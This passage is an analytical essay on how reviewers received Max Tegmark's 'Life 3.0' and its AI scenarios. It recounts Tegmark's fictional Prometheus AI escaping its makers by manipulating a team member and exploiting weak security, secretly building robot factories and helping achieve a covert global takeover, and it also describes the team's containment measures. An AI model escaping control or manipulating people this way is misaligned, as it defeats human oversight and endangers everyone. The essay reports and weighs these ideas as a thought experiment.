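# How reviewers received Max Tegmark's "Life 3.0" and its scenarios for advanced AI

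## What the book said in August 2017

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, published by Knopf on 29 August 2017, is a popular-science book about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do to the future of life. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), known for his work on cosmology. In the spring of 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large risks from technology. His co-founders were his wife Meia, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Their first big goal was to make AI safety a mainstream part of AI research. With the book, Tegmark took that campaign to general readers.

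The AI those readers knew was narrow. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, had built a program that taught itself to play old Atari arcade games. Tegmark explains in *Life 3.0* that the program used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network predicts how many points each permitted key press will gain on average and the program presses the key with the highest prediction. The program learned 49 games and beat its human testers on more than half of them, as Frank Rose noted in *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), a review for the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It combined a network that estimated each side's chance of winning, a second network that predicted likely moves, and a conventional search through the best candidates. Neither system could hold a conversation. Researchers were still testing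 whether machines could work out whom the word "they" refers to in an ambiguous sentence, and ChatGPT would not be released for another five years.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life as any "process that can retain its complexity and replicate", which can include machines. He classifies living things by how much of their "hardware" (the body) and "software" (the knowledge and rules that control it) they can redesign.

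Tegmark calls bacteria Life 1.0. Some of them swim towards sugar, an evolved behaviour coded in their DNA that no single bacterium learned. Humans are Life 2.0, because their bodies evolved but they learn most of their software. A person's DNA holds about a gigabyte of information and the connections in the brain about 100 terabytes, so nobody could be born speaking perfect English. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would design its hardware as well. In the passage that became Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, Tegmark admits that the boundaries are loose and says that mice might count as 1.1, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1.

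His other definitions are equally broad. Intelligence is the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. None of these definitions includes consciousness. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in Tegmark's sense because its flight is most easily explained by its target, and whether it feels anything makes no difference to the person it is chasing. For the same reason, he worries about competence rather than malice. People who flood an anthill to build a dam do so because they have a different goal and the means to reach it, not because they hate ants.

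### What Tegmark claimed about dates

Tegmark gives no date for AGI. He writes that many AI researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive in the coming century, "perhaps even during our lifetime", and he lists as myths both the claim that superhuman AGI will definitely come this century and the claim that it definitely won't. FLI had polled the AI researchers at its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on when human-level AGI would be at least 50% likely. The median answer was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark concludes that "we simply don't know".

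Tegmark describes three camps among the experts. Digital utopians, whose most influential voice is Google co-founder Larry Page, expect digital life to take over from biological life and welcome the change. Techno-skeptics think superhuman AGI is centuries off. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure superhuman AGI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark's own camp, the "beneficial-AI movement", includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Its members think AGI this century is a real possibility and that a good outcome will take work.

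Tegmark wants safety research to start early even if AGI is not close, because some of the problems may take decades to solve. He compares this research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

### The Omega story

The book opens with a story about a machine that surpasses its makers in a weekend. In the story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus. It lags behind people in many areas, including social skills, but the team has pushed it hard to excel at programming AI systems. They are following the British mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beats people at all intellectual work can design a better machine, which can then design a better one still.

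The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself as version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0 is running by two in the afternoon and far exceeds every benchmark the team has set. By nightfall version 10.0 can do acceptably well at about half of the task categories on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for chores such as transcribing audio or labelling images. The Omegas run Prometheus's task programs on servers they rent from Amazon, earn more than two dollars for every dollar of rent, and double their money every eight hours. They stop increasing their earnings at about $1 million a day, for fear of attracting notice.

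The team plans its next steps around the fear that Prometheus might escape. The main machine has no internet connection. Each task program runs inside a stripped-down simulated computer, and for transcription the team wipes the program's memory after every audio file. Computer games would earn far more, but a game needs full access to the player's hardware, and the team's security specialist warns that Prometheus could use one to get out. The team chooses films instead, which it believes carry no such risk, and watches Prometheus's first animated feature on Sunday night.

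The Omegas open a streaming site the Friday after that weekend. It takes in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three. The Omegas hide their ownership behind shell companies. They also hire scientists and engineers around the world and give them research reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years these teams are building better computer hardware than anyone has ever had, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus. Before this work began, Prometheus had redesigned only its software, so it did not yet fit Tegmark's definition of Life 3.0.

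The Omegas turn to politics last. Within a year of the launch, they add free news channels without advertising. They run the channels at a deliberate loss and win the public's trust. About two years after the launch, they begin using that trust to build support for seven slogans, among them democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders, with the hidden aim of wearing down every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus selected. A humanitarian alliance funded by Omega companies takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the planet. Tegmark does not say what the Omegas intend to do with this control.

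In Tegmark's story, the machine's abilities grow over days, but its owners, the Omegas, take years to gain power, so an objection to one speed doesn't necessarily apply to the other. The Omegas make money and win a film audience within months, but they don't start their persuasion campaign until the third year, and Tegmark later writes that they took "many years" to finish. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson's critical review on Overcoming Bias, instead describes the team taking over the news media, education and then the world "over the next few months".

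### The version in which Prometheus escapes

In the fourth chapter Tegmark returns to the story and asks what would follow if the team's chief executive secretly had the goals of Hitler or Stalin, or if armed agents raided the building and took the technology. He then supposes that people lose control. The Omegas have told Prometheus to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, and Tegmark reasons that it could do that sooner if it escaped their control. An adult locked in a cell by five-year-olds, he argues, would likewise try to get out, even while wishing the children well. In this version Prometheus frees itself by manipulating a member of the team and exploiting weak computer security.

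The takeover then follows the same route, but much faster. Prometheus sells the computer games that the Omegas had avoided and makes $250 million in the first week. It floods the internet with its own articles, reviews and patent applications, and it builds hidden robot factories that the Omegas would never have allowed.

Tegmark presents both versions as possibilities rather than forecasts. Both combine a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, with a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls the Earth. He reports that well-known researchers disagree about whether either is likely, and he spends part of the same chapter on slower takeoffs in which competitors keep up. He chose the fast cases "not because they're necessarily the most likely" but because anyone who cannot rule them out ought to prepare for them. This reasoning requires only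 that the story be hard to dismiss, and it does not include Tegmark's own estimate of the odds.

### The twelve aftermath scenarios

The fifth chapter describes twelve scenarios for what the world might look like after the race to AGI. Tegmark says the list is not exhaustive and that he picked the scenarios to span the range of possibilities. Just before the book was published, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised all twelve for FLI. The table condenses that summary and adds a last column showing whether superintelligence exists in each scenario.

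| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and AIs live in peace under property rights | Yes, many |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes, ruling |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads share a world with no property and a guaranteed income | Not yet |
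| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone from building a rival to it | Yes, one |
| Protector god | A hidden AI raises human happiness but lets people feel in charge | Yes, hidden |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use its inventions, for good or ill | Yes, captive |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs | Yes |
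| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps a few unhappy humans | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research for good | Never |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish | Never |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out first, for example through nuclear war or engineered disease | Never |

In three of the twelve scenarios, nobody ever builds superintelligence. Two of those three have titles that could mislead. In "1984", human rulers prevent superintelligent AI from being built, rather than using it to watch their subjects. In "self-destruction", humanity is killed by some other danger, such as war or disease. The egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark took from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, also lacks superintelligence, but he doubts that this society could last, because its technology would keep improving until someone or something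 created superintelligence. The gatekeeper is his remedy for that weakness, but it would halt technological progress forever.

Several scenarios continue the Omega story. If Prometheus never escapes, the result is the enslaved god. If the team willingly gives it control, the result may be the benevolent dictator or the protector god. Tegmark raises objections even to the pleasant outcomes. In the libertarian utopia, only property rights protect humans, and he sees no reason why machines that need nothing from people should keep respecting those rights. The enslaved god would be only as good as the people controlling it, and if it were conscious, keeping it captive might itself be wrong.

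Tegmark declines to choose among the book's twelve futures and asks readers to decide. He also put the question to the public in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) on FLI's website, where FLI published charts of the answers from the first 14,866 respondents. They said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper ought to be conscious, whether life should spread into space and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The respondents volunteered for a survey that accompanied the book, so their answers are a poor guide to what the wider public wanted in 2017.

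### What Tegmark wanted done

The largest item on his agenda is goal alignment, or making an AI's goals match those of people. He divides it into three tasks: getting a machine to learn human goals, to adopt them, and to keep them while it redesigns itself. The third worries him most, since people often drop their childhood goals as they grow up. Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, cites his comparison to a four-year-old who plans to live in a giant gingerbread house once she is grown. Tegmark thinks nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to stay friendly, or whether anyone can. There is also the ethical problem of whose goals to use. He calls this and the technical problem "crucial ones that need to be solved before any superintelligence is developed", a line Hanson quotes in his Overcoming Bias review.

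Tegmark also argues that safety research has to come before the first accident when a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits. People learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the extinguisher, the alarm and the fire brigade, but he says this method fails when one accident can do that much harm. For the same reason, he points out, society already spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety.

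Tegmark wanted an international agreement to restrict weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, and over 17,000 other people, had signed an open letter on the subject. The letter warned that such weapons need no costly or rare materials, so they would become cheap and common and eventually reach terrorists and warlords through the black market.

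The book opens with the tale of one team and closes with the tale of another, FLI. The Puerto Rico conference had produced an open letter, eventually signed by more than 8,000 people, calling for AI that is beneficial as well as capable. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had also pledged money there for safety research. A later meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles for the development of AI, which Tegmark presents as a sign that the field could guide itself. Johnson, reading the principles nine years later, found them somewhat naive and compared them to United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores.

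## The first reviews, July 2017 to January 2018

The American book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly reviewed *Life 3.0* on 10 July 2017, seven weeks before it went on sale. Newspapers and science journals followed from August, and Physics Today printed a review on 1 January 2018. Most reviewers admired Tegmark's explanations. In *When Machines Run Amok*, his Wall Street Journal review, Frank Rose was sceptical about much of the rest of the book but found Tegmark's account of how a circuit or a brain could produce thought "both elegant and enlightening".

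Brian Keating (2018), a fellow physicist, complained in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, his review for Physics Today, that Tegmark's definition of life was so narrow that it might exclude a bacterium and include a thermostat. In fact, the definition includes bacteria and excludes thermostats, because it requires a living thing to replicate.

### Whether the safety agenda makes sense

The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer" and noted a tension in its advice: Tegmark calls for strong controls on AI, yet accepts that controlling, in the reviewer's words, "such godlike entities will be almost impossible". His position on timing and goals partly resolves this tension. He wants the research finished before anyone builds a superintelligence, while people are still in control, and he puts more hope in a machine that shares human goals than in one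 that people hold captive. But he isn't sure that anyone can solve goal alignment, and if nobody can, the only safe course is not to build the machine.

Steven Poole gave a fuller defence of the agenda in the Telegraph on 27 August. The South African site TimesLIVE reprinted the review as *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots*. Poole imagines a sceptic asking why anyone should worry about superintelligence when global warming is already here. He answers that even a very small chance of an extinction-level catastrophe in the near future deserves attention, although researchers' estimates of when superintelligence will arrive run from a decade or two to never. He puts superintelligence in the same class of risk as an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs.

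Poole is less confident about what the work would achieve. An AI told to maximise human happiness might cut out people's brains and connect them to a heavenly virtual reality, or keep the majority entertained by regularly sacrificing a few. To prevent that, someone would have to state human values with complete rigour, and Poole takes millennia of war and moral philosophy as evidence that people don't share a single set. He also doubts that anyone could predict the behaviour of a being as far above humans as humans are above ants. Tegmark makes the same point by imagining a mouse that builds a human-level AI and expects it to want cities made of cheese.

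These doubts somewhat weaken Poole's own asteroid argument, because a small chance of catastrophe justifies research only if the research could reduce that chance. Astronomers can track an asteroid and engineers can work out how hard to push it, but people would first have to agree on what they want a superintelligence to do. Some safety work is useful even to people who don't share a moral philosophy. Rose gives the example of learning how to switch off an intelligent machine before things get out of hand.

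The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who reviewed the book for the Guardian on 22 September, also worried about philosophy, and about how little time was left for it. In extracts published by Penguin Books Australia, he wanted AI near the top of the political agenda and thought politicians had hardly noticed it. His main objection, in a longer extract on the review aggregator Book Marks, was that the book "soon bumps up against the limits of present-day political debates". Philosophers have argued about consciousness and free will for thousands of years without agreeing, which did little harm while nobody could build a mind. Harari thought engineers would now need answers by a deadline. He was not a disinterested reader, because he had written *Homo Deus*, a rival book about the future that Poole called "peculiar" and less reliable than Tegmark's.

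Reviewers gave different accounts of how many experts agreed with Tegmark. Oliver Moody, writing for the Times, credited him with "a remarkable consensus" that AI researchers should work on digital chains strong enough to hold a superintelligent machine, according to extracts from Penguin Random House, the book's American publisher. Rose reported that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligence getting out of control, and that critics had attacked its supporters as Luddites. He also reported that some 1,200 people in AI had endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles. A researcher can endorse a general statement about beneficial AI without thinking superintelligence is dangerous, so both accounts could be true, and the signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than Moody's phrase suggests.

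Stuart Russell reviewed the book for Nature on 31 August. Tegmark counts him as part of the beneficial-AI movement, so his approval was unsurprising. Penguin Random House quotes him as calling the book "far from the last word on AI and the future" but a fascinating glimpse of the thinking required. The science journalist Dan Falk described the Nature review as positive in *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (Undark, 17 November). Falk himself thought Tegmark was "quite reasonably" asking people to think carefully about AI.

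Keating, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, was persuaded too. He accepted the argument that people usually learn from their mistakes but could not risk mistakes or delay with superintelligence. But he wanted to know what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources, and he noticed that Tegmark seemed to expect future AI to be immune to software bugs. A safety plan that assumes bug-free machines would be a poor one, since faulty code helped cause some of the past disasters Tegmark describes.

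Keating was also irritated by what he called "hagiography" of Elon Musk and by repeated plugs for funding FLI. Tegmark helped run FLI, which raised money for the safety research he advocated, so readers had reason to compare his argument with those of people who had less at stake, though his interest doesn't make it wrong.

### Whether AGI is near enough to matter

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, another trade magazine, overstated Tegmark's certainty by writing that "superhuman AGI will happen" because computers are improving faster than brains. Tegmark's position is that nobody knows. The reviewer also warned that prophecies "have a dreadful record", but this criticism applies more to the reviewer's summary than to the book.

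The way Tegmark divides the book could make AGI seem more certain than he thinks it is. Falk notes that the second half turns to what happens when machines outperform people at everything, and after several chapters a reader could forget that this may never happen.

As evidence that general AI might be possible, Rose describes how Tegmark was impressed in 2014 when he watched DeepMind's program learn Breakout, a 1970s arcade game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a bouncing ball. The program played badly at first but soon found a very effective technique that nobody at DeepMind had thought of. Rose concedes that arcade games are very far from general intelligence, but he reasons that a program that can teach itself games might teach itself many other things, slowly at first and then faster.

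The program learned Breakout by pursuing a score. Many human tasks have no score, so its success couldn't show that the method would work for them. Rose doesn't claim otherwise, and he writes that nobody really knows whether a machine will ever have general intelligence.

Two reviewers pointed readers to *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the route from the AI of 2017 to AGI. The computer scientist Haym Hirsh, in a August *Science* review quoted by Penguin Random House, described *Life 3.0* as "original, accessible, and provocative" and a complement to Bostrom's "more detailed analysis" of that route. Brian Clegg, who gave *Life 3.0* three stars on the Popular Science Books blog in September, also thought that it probably needed reading alongside Bostrom. Neither comment counts against Tegmark's purpose, but someone who doubted that AGI was coming would have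 found a fuller case elsewhere.

Falk spent much of his review on the part of the book that doesn't depend on AGI. Tegmark discusses "robojudges", programs that could read thousands of legal briefs in an instant and decide cases without the failings of human judges. Human judges give harsher verdicts when they are hungry, according to an Israeli study he cites. Falk was relieved that Tegmark also saw the drawbacks. A 2016 study had found that software for predicting reoffending was biased against African Americans. It also becomes harder to find out why AI systems produce a particular result as they advance, and Tegmark asks whether a convicted defendant deserves a better explanation than that a program had learned from a lot of data.

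Rose highlighted unemployment, which might begin with Uber drivers and eventually reach the computer scientists whose machines had learned to program themselves. He also described Tegmark's bumblebee-sized drones, which could kill chosen people by drilling into their skulls. The Kirkus reviewer agreed that mass unemployment was coming but thought Tegmark's remedies for it "a stretch". These concerns gave readers who dismissed superintelligence a reason to take AI policy seriously, though they were not evidence that superintelligence was any closer.

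### Whether the scenarios help anyone think

Clegg expected to dislike the Omega story, because fiction in science books makes him nervous, but he liked it because it read like a factual account of a growing business. He called it "semi-plausible" and "genuinely thought-provoking", but found the long list of aftermath scenarios dull and wished the whole book were half its length. He responded to Tegmark's chapter on the next billion years with "So what?" and wrote that listening to futurology is a bit like hearing about somebody else's dream.

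Other reviewers enjoyed the same material. Clive Cookson (2017), in the Financial Times review *Superintelligence*, liked the idea of AI from Earth spreading through the galaxy, according to the extract on Book Marks. He did not accept Tegmark's argument that humans are probably alone in the universe, and hoped that our successors would meet other civilisations on the way. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, in a 30 August round-up titled *3 science books compelling enough to speak to all readers*, predicted that much of the book would "quietly terrify" people, particularly the prospect of power grids and financial networks running with less and less human input.

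In his Booklist review, which the library service LibraryAware reproduces, Gilbert Taylor misreads Tegmark's list of twelve futures as twelve types of superhuman intelligence. Four of those futures contain no superintelligence.

Falk found Tegmark's discussion of consciousness "remarkably thorough", and the Kirkus reviewer thought the chapter was fine work. It comes near the end of the book, after the scenarios, so readers meet the enslaved god and the descendants who replace humanity before Tegmark has properly discussed whether a machine could feel anything. The answer makes a large difference to whether either future would be good.

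Rose also complained that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his scenarios, which makes the whole exercise "seem divorced from reality". In these scenarios, an all-knowing AI might act as a protector god, wipe people out, or keep them as show animals, as people kept some horses after the car arrived. Tegmark observes that the number of horses in the United States fell by almost 90% between 1915 and 1960. Rose argued that nobody can know which of these outcomes would happen, and that Tegmark doesn't try to say.

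Rose also reports Tegmark's reply that he wants readers to decide what should happen instead of being told what will. Other reviewers quoted passages in which Tegmark makes the same case. Poole cites his warning that it is a mistake to ask passively what will happen, as if the future were fixed. *Tegmark, Life 3.0* (2017), a short review posted on the blog Reading the Markets on 27 August, gives the aim as to "find shared goals to plan and work for".

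The reply answers part of the objection. People can say whether they would rather live under a gatekeeper or in an egalitarian utopia without knowing how likely either is. Tegmark also helps them a little by raising objections even to the pleasant futures, so the list is more critical than Rose makes it sound.

A reader who chooses the protector god still needs to know whether anyone could build one, and which decisions would lead there rather than to the enslaved god. Asking readers which future they want helps even less with the conquerors scenario, in which AI gets rid of humanity, because few would want that. They need to know how likely it is and what would prevent it. Tegmark argues separately that people should prepare for a fast takeoff unless they can rule it out. This gives them a reason to fund safety research, but it doesn't tell them which danger to work on first.

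In the Penguin Random House extract, Moody approves of Tegmark's neutrality, describing him as "not personally wedded to any of these ideas" and as asking readers only to make up their own minds. Clegg thought Tegmark "frustratingly specific" about things that nobody is likely to predict, though he granted that Tegmark admits this. Clegg's criticism is compatible with Rose's, because a detailed story can still give no odds, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. The scenarios are therefore better at showing readers what a future might be like than at helping them judge whether to expect it.

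Rose's final complaint was that the website where Tegmark invited readers to continue the discussion was "chockablock with promo material for the book", though the advertising doesn't affect whether the question is a good one.

### Endorsements and sales

The most famous people who praised the book were endorsers rather than reviewers. Musk called it "a compelling guide" to the choices ahead, and the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended it as a way into "the most important conversation of our time". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same words, which closely follow Tegmark's own description of the debate about AI. Jaan Tallinn, another endorser, had co-founded FLI with Tegmark, and Musk had pledged money for safety research at FLI's first conference. Rose named Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who also endorsed the book, alongside Tegmark as leading advocates of AI safety. Their praise shows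 that Tegmark's allies thought he had presented their case well, but it is not independent evidence that the case is right.

The publishers' extracts from real reviews also need care, because they tend to leave out the criticism. The table compares four extracts with fuller versions.

| Review | What the publisher quoted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Penguin Random House: "Exhilarating" and "Engrossing" | "Demoralizing", and the point about impossible controls |
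| Wall Street Journal | Penguin Random House: praise for the explanations, and a note that many computer scientists disagree | Rose's "divorced from reality" and his remarks on self-promotion |
| Kirkus Reviews | Penguin Books Australia: most readers "will find the narrative irresistible" | "Often wildly speculative" |
| Guardian | Penguin Books Australia: Harari's praise for the book's "accessible and engaging" style | Harari's objection about political debate, which Book Marks includes |

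Hirsh's and Moody's opinions come from extracts of this kind, so the lack of serious criticism in them means little.

Reviewers for library publications disagreed with newspaper reviewers about who should read the book. Rose thought it had much to offer the general reader. Natalie Browning, in a Library Journal review reproduced by LibraryAware, called it a must-read for people entrenched in technology but "not for the casual reader". John Beidler, in Choice, a review magazine for academic libraries, recommended it to graduate students, faculty and professionals.

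The book still sold well. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2017) puts *Life 3.0* at number 11 on the list dated 17 September, which covered its first five days on sale. A week later it was number 15, the last place on LibraryAware's copy of the list. The New York Times appears not to have reviewed the book. Its coverage consists of those lists and a report on Barack Obama's favourites of 2018, which the Ugandan site Pulse republished as *Barack Obama's Favorite Book of 2018 Was 'Becoming.'* (2018). The report includes *Life 3.0* among Obama's 29 choices, without comment. On its British site, Penguin calls the book an "international bestseller" and says that the Daily Telegraph and the Times both picked it as a book of the year, but gives no sales figure.

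## The longer critiques, 2017 to 2020

Most newspaper reviewers who doubted a sudden AI takeover said so in a sentence or two, but the economist Robin Hanson argued the point at length in his Overcoming Bias review, "Tegmark's Book of Foom". "Foom" is a nickname for a fast takeoff in which an AI improves itself. Hanson thinks the book's real subject is foom rather than life that redesigns its own hardware, and that Tegmark gives readers very little reason to expect foom.

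Technology has mostly improved gradually, Hanson points out, and leading teams have usually been only a little ahead of their rivals. Tegmark agrees that AI had followed this pattern so far, describing "fairly steady progress". Hanson therefore wants an argument that future AI will be different, and he finds four claims in the book that might supply one:

- Engineers can find simple, powerful designs for a mind.
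- Nobody could catch a secret team that grew fast enough.
- History tends towards coordination on an ever larger scale.
- A world with several superintelligences would be unstable.

"Pardon me if I'm underwhelmed," he writes.

### Simple designs and fast growth

Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. He points to flight, where engineers only worked out how to build a mechanical bird in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers first flew, and the aviation industry showed no interest in switching to it. Hanson sees little reason to rely on this suspicion, because people haven't usually found such simple and powerful designs in related systems.

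In the book, though, Tegmark uses the aeroplane example to argue that engineers will probably build AGI from scratch before anyone copies a human brain into a computer. It is a good precedent for that claim but a poor one for foom, since aircraft improved over decades and many companies built them.

Hanson also doubts that an AI could learn the way foom requires. On his reading, Tegmark expects a machine to first become more intelligent in general, without getting better at most particular tasks, and then to master any task with modest data and hardware. If people learned this way, they would spend their early years on critical thinking and pick up useful skills afterwards. But real students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. Many struggle with an exam question that differs only slightly from what they heard in a lecture a month before, even when they are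 motivated.

Human learning is fair evidence about general intelligence, but it can't show what the limits of machines are. Prometheus also learns more like a student than Hanson suggests. In the version printed in Nautilus, it is bad at making films on its first Sunday morning and improves by watching a few hundred, at about a minute each. The story differs from human experience mainly in how fast Prometheus learns.

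Hanson's list leaves out Tegmark's fullest argument about speed, which comes from Nick Bostrom. It compares the effort going into improving an AI with the difficulty of each improvement. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, the AI's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to itself, dI/dt = kI for some constant k, and doubles every (ln 2)/k. But if the difficulty rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion. Tegmark reports that Bostrom has arguments for the difficulty going either way, and he leaves both possibilities open. The equation therefore gives a condition for an explosion but no evidence that AI will meet it.

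Even exponential growth can be slow. Tegmark says the doubling time depends on whether the AI can improve through new software, which it might write in minutes, or needs new hardware, which could take months or years. An intelligence explosion could also begin only once the AI cost much less than a programmer's wages. If the first human-level AGI cost $1 million per hour of human-level work, people would keep doing the programming because they would be far cheaper.

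Other reviewers accepted a fast takeoff on less evidence than Hanson wanted. *Reading List* (2018), a favourable review on the Fourmilab website, describes an AI that goes from human level to far beyond it in one night while people sleep. The reviewer points out that the computing power available at a constant cost has doubled about every two years for a century, and that by most estimates computers will match the brain's capacity between 2030 and 2070. This trend is a reason to expect powerful machines, but it is gradual. Cheaper computers also help every team, so they don't explain how one team would get far ahead.

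James Bloodworth (2018), who reviewed the paperback for UnHerd, found most of the book's projections plausible because Tegmark explains the steps that might lead to them. Clear steps make an outcome easier to imagine, but Hanson was asking how likely the steps were.

### A lead that nobody could close

Hanson's best point is that Tegmark's secret-team scenario describes only what would happen if a team found a way to double its AI's ability every few hours. Tegmark is right that rivals who needed months to copy it would then fall hopelessly behind. The chance of this kind of takeover is the chance that a team finds such a fast method, multiplied by the chance that it then stays ahead.

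Suppose the chance of finding the method is one in a thousand and the team would keep its lead nine times out of ten. The chance of a takeover is then 0.09%. Even if the team were certain to keep its lead, the chance would be only 0.1%. To raise it much further, Tegmark would need evidence that somebody can find the method.

Tegmark himself gives reasons to doubt that a team could keep such a lead. He says it would be hard to hide so large a project from state surveillance, even with the technology of 2017. He also says the Omegas get rich only because they have a monopoly. If other companies had software that could do the same online tasks, competition would push the price of that work down to almost nothing, and nobody would double their money every day. He expects that competitors would have ample time to catch up if the takeoff lasted decades.

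Hanson gets one detail of the story wrong. He writes that Prometheus improves without vast amounts of hardware or large sets of data on how people had done the tasks before. In Nautilus, the machine fills long rows of racks in a vast room and holds a copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia and Twitter. Hanson may still be right about the data, because an encyclopedia is not a record of people transcribing audio files. The hardware helps explain how Prometheus could improve so much in a day through software alone. But it also makes the project more expensive and harder to hide, so the mistake barely weakens Hanson's case.

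### One power or many

Hanson responds to the claim about coordination by arguing that a slow historical trend towards working together over greater distances hardly implies that a single AI will suddenly appear and take over. The closest precedent he sees for such a takeover, or "foom", is when humans first acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another. But those abilities didn't appear suddenly, and people took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

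Tegmark's claim about the trend is weaker than Hanson implies. He traces it from cells that formed animals to villages, empires and the global economy, and notes that the parts usually kept much of their independence. He also gives a physical reason why one AI might struggle to control everything. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark calculates that this delay would feel like four months to a small AI performing a billion operations a second, so asking a planet-sized AI for permission would be like sending letters across the Atlantic in Columbus's day. He concludes that nobody knows whether superintelligence would concentrate power or spread it.

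Tegmark is more inclined to doubt that several superintelligences would stay in balance. He asks why they should do so for millennia instead of merging or letting the cleverest take over. If rival groups of people each controlled a superintelligence, whoever believed theirs was stronger might strike first. Hanson replies that related systems haven't usually collapsed into one. Nuclear powers have faced a similar temptation for decades and none has launched a first strike, although that is a short record compared with millennia. Even if a balance failed after a thousand years, that wouldn't show that one team could take over within a few years.

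### How much humility proves

Hanson treats Tegmark's plea for humility as another weak argument for foom. Some people had told Tegmark they were sure that one scenario or another wouldn't happen. Tegmark replies that for every scenario in the chapter, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility.

That is a low standard. It is a good reason not to call a fast takeoff impossible, but someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand can agree with it as easily as someone who puts them at one in three. The dates Tegmark collected were just as uncertain. The median guess was 2055 at FLI's 2015 conference and 2047 at a follow-up two years later. Neither date deserves much confidence if two years of discussion and progress can move the median by eight years.

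But Hanson makes the book sound more certain than it is. When he quotes Tegmark on the controversy over fast takeoffs, he cuts the sentence in which Tegmark says "we simply don't know yet". He summarizes Tegmark as saying that humanity *probably* faces extinction unless people quickly solve ethics and computer security, but Tegmark never gives such odds. Several of the passages he quotes come from discussions of other subjects. Even so, Tegmark opens with a long story about a fast takeoff, and Hanson had good reason to expect more evidence for it.

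### Acting before the first accident

Tegmark's case for early research depends only on the possibility that a single accident might be too damaging to learn from, so a takeover need not be likely. He told PRI (2017) that people must win a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which they manage it. He also thought technology could not be stopped, so waiting would not keep the danger from growing.

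Hanson isn't convinced that technology in general increasingly needs this kind of foresight. He thinks nuclear power is a particularly bad example because excessive precautionary regulation more or less killed it. Even if there were such a trend, he says, Tegmark would still be treating AI as a huge exception, a technology that could kill everyone the first time something went wrong.

Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had reviewed the book for *Nature*, later drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he blames the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for the industry's decline. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. The slowdown fits Hanson's explanation as well as Russell's, because an accident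 can frighten governments into stricter rules. If that happened, preventing the accidents would also have spared the industry much of the regulation.

Hanson was sceptical about Tegmark's policies too. He thought Tegmark's arguments against autonomous weapons applied to all offensive military technology. He argued that since countries rarely ban weapons, a campaign should choose one that is unusually harmful and unusually easy to police, and he wasn't sure military robots were either. He also objected that Tegmark's basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might fail if the government paying it couldn't draw on the wealth that AI produced elsewhere.

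In the "descendants" scenario, where AIs replace humanity as its heirs, Tegmark asks whether people could be sure that the machines had really adopted human values. Hanson joked that his own children had never given him such a guarantee. This is a fair objection to demanding certainty, though parents have long experience of how human children turn out.

### Minds without bodies
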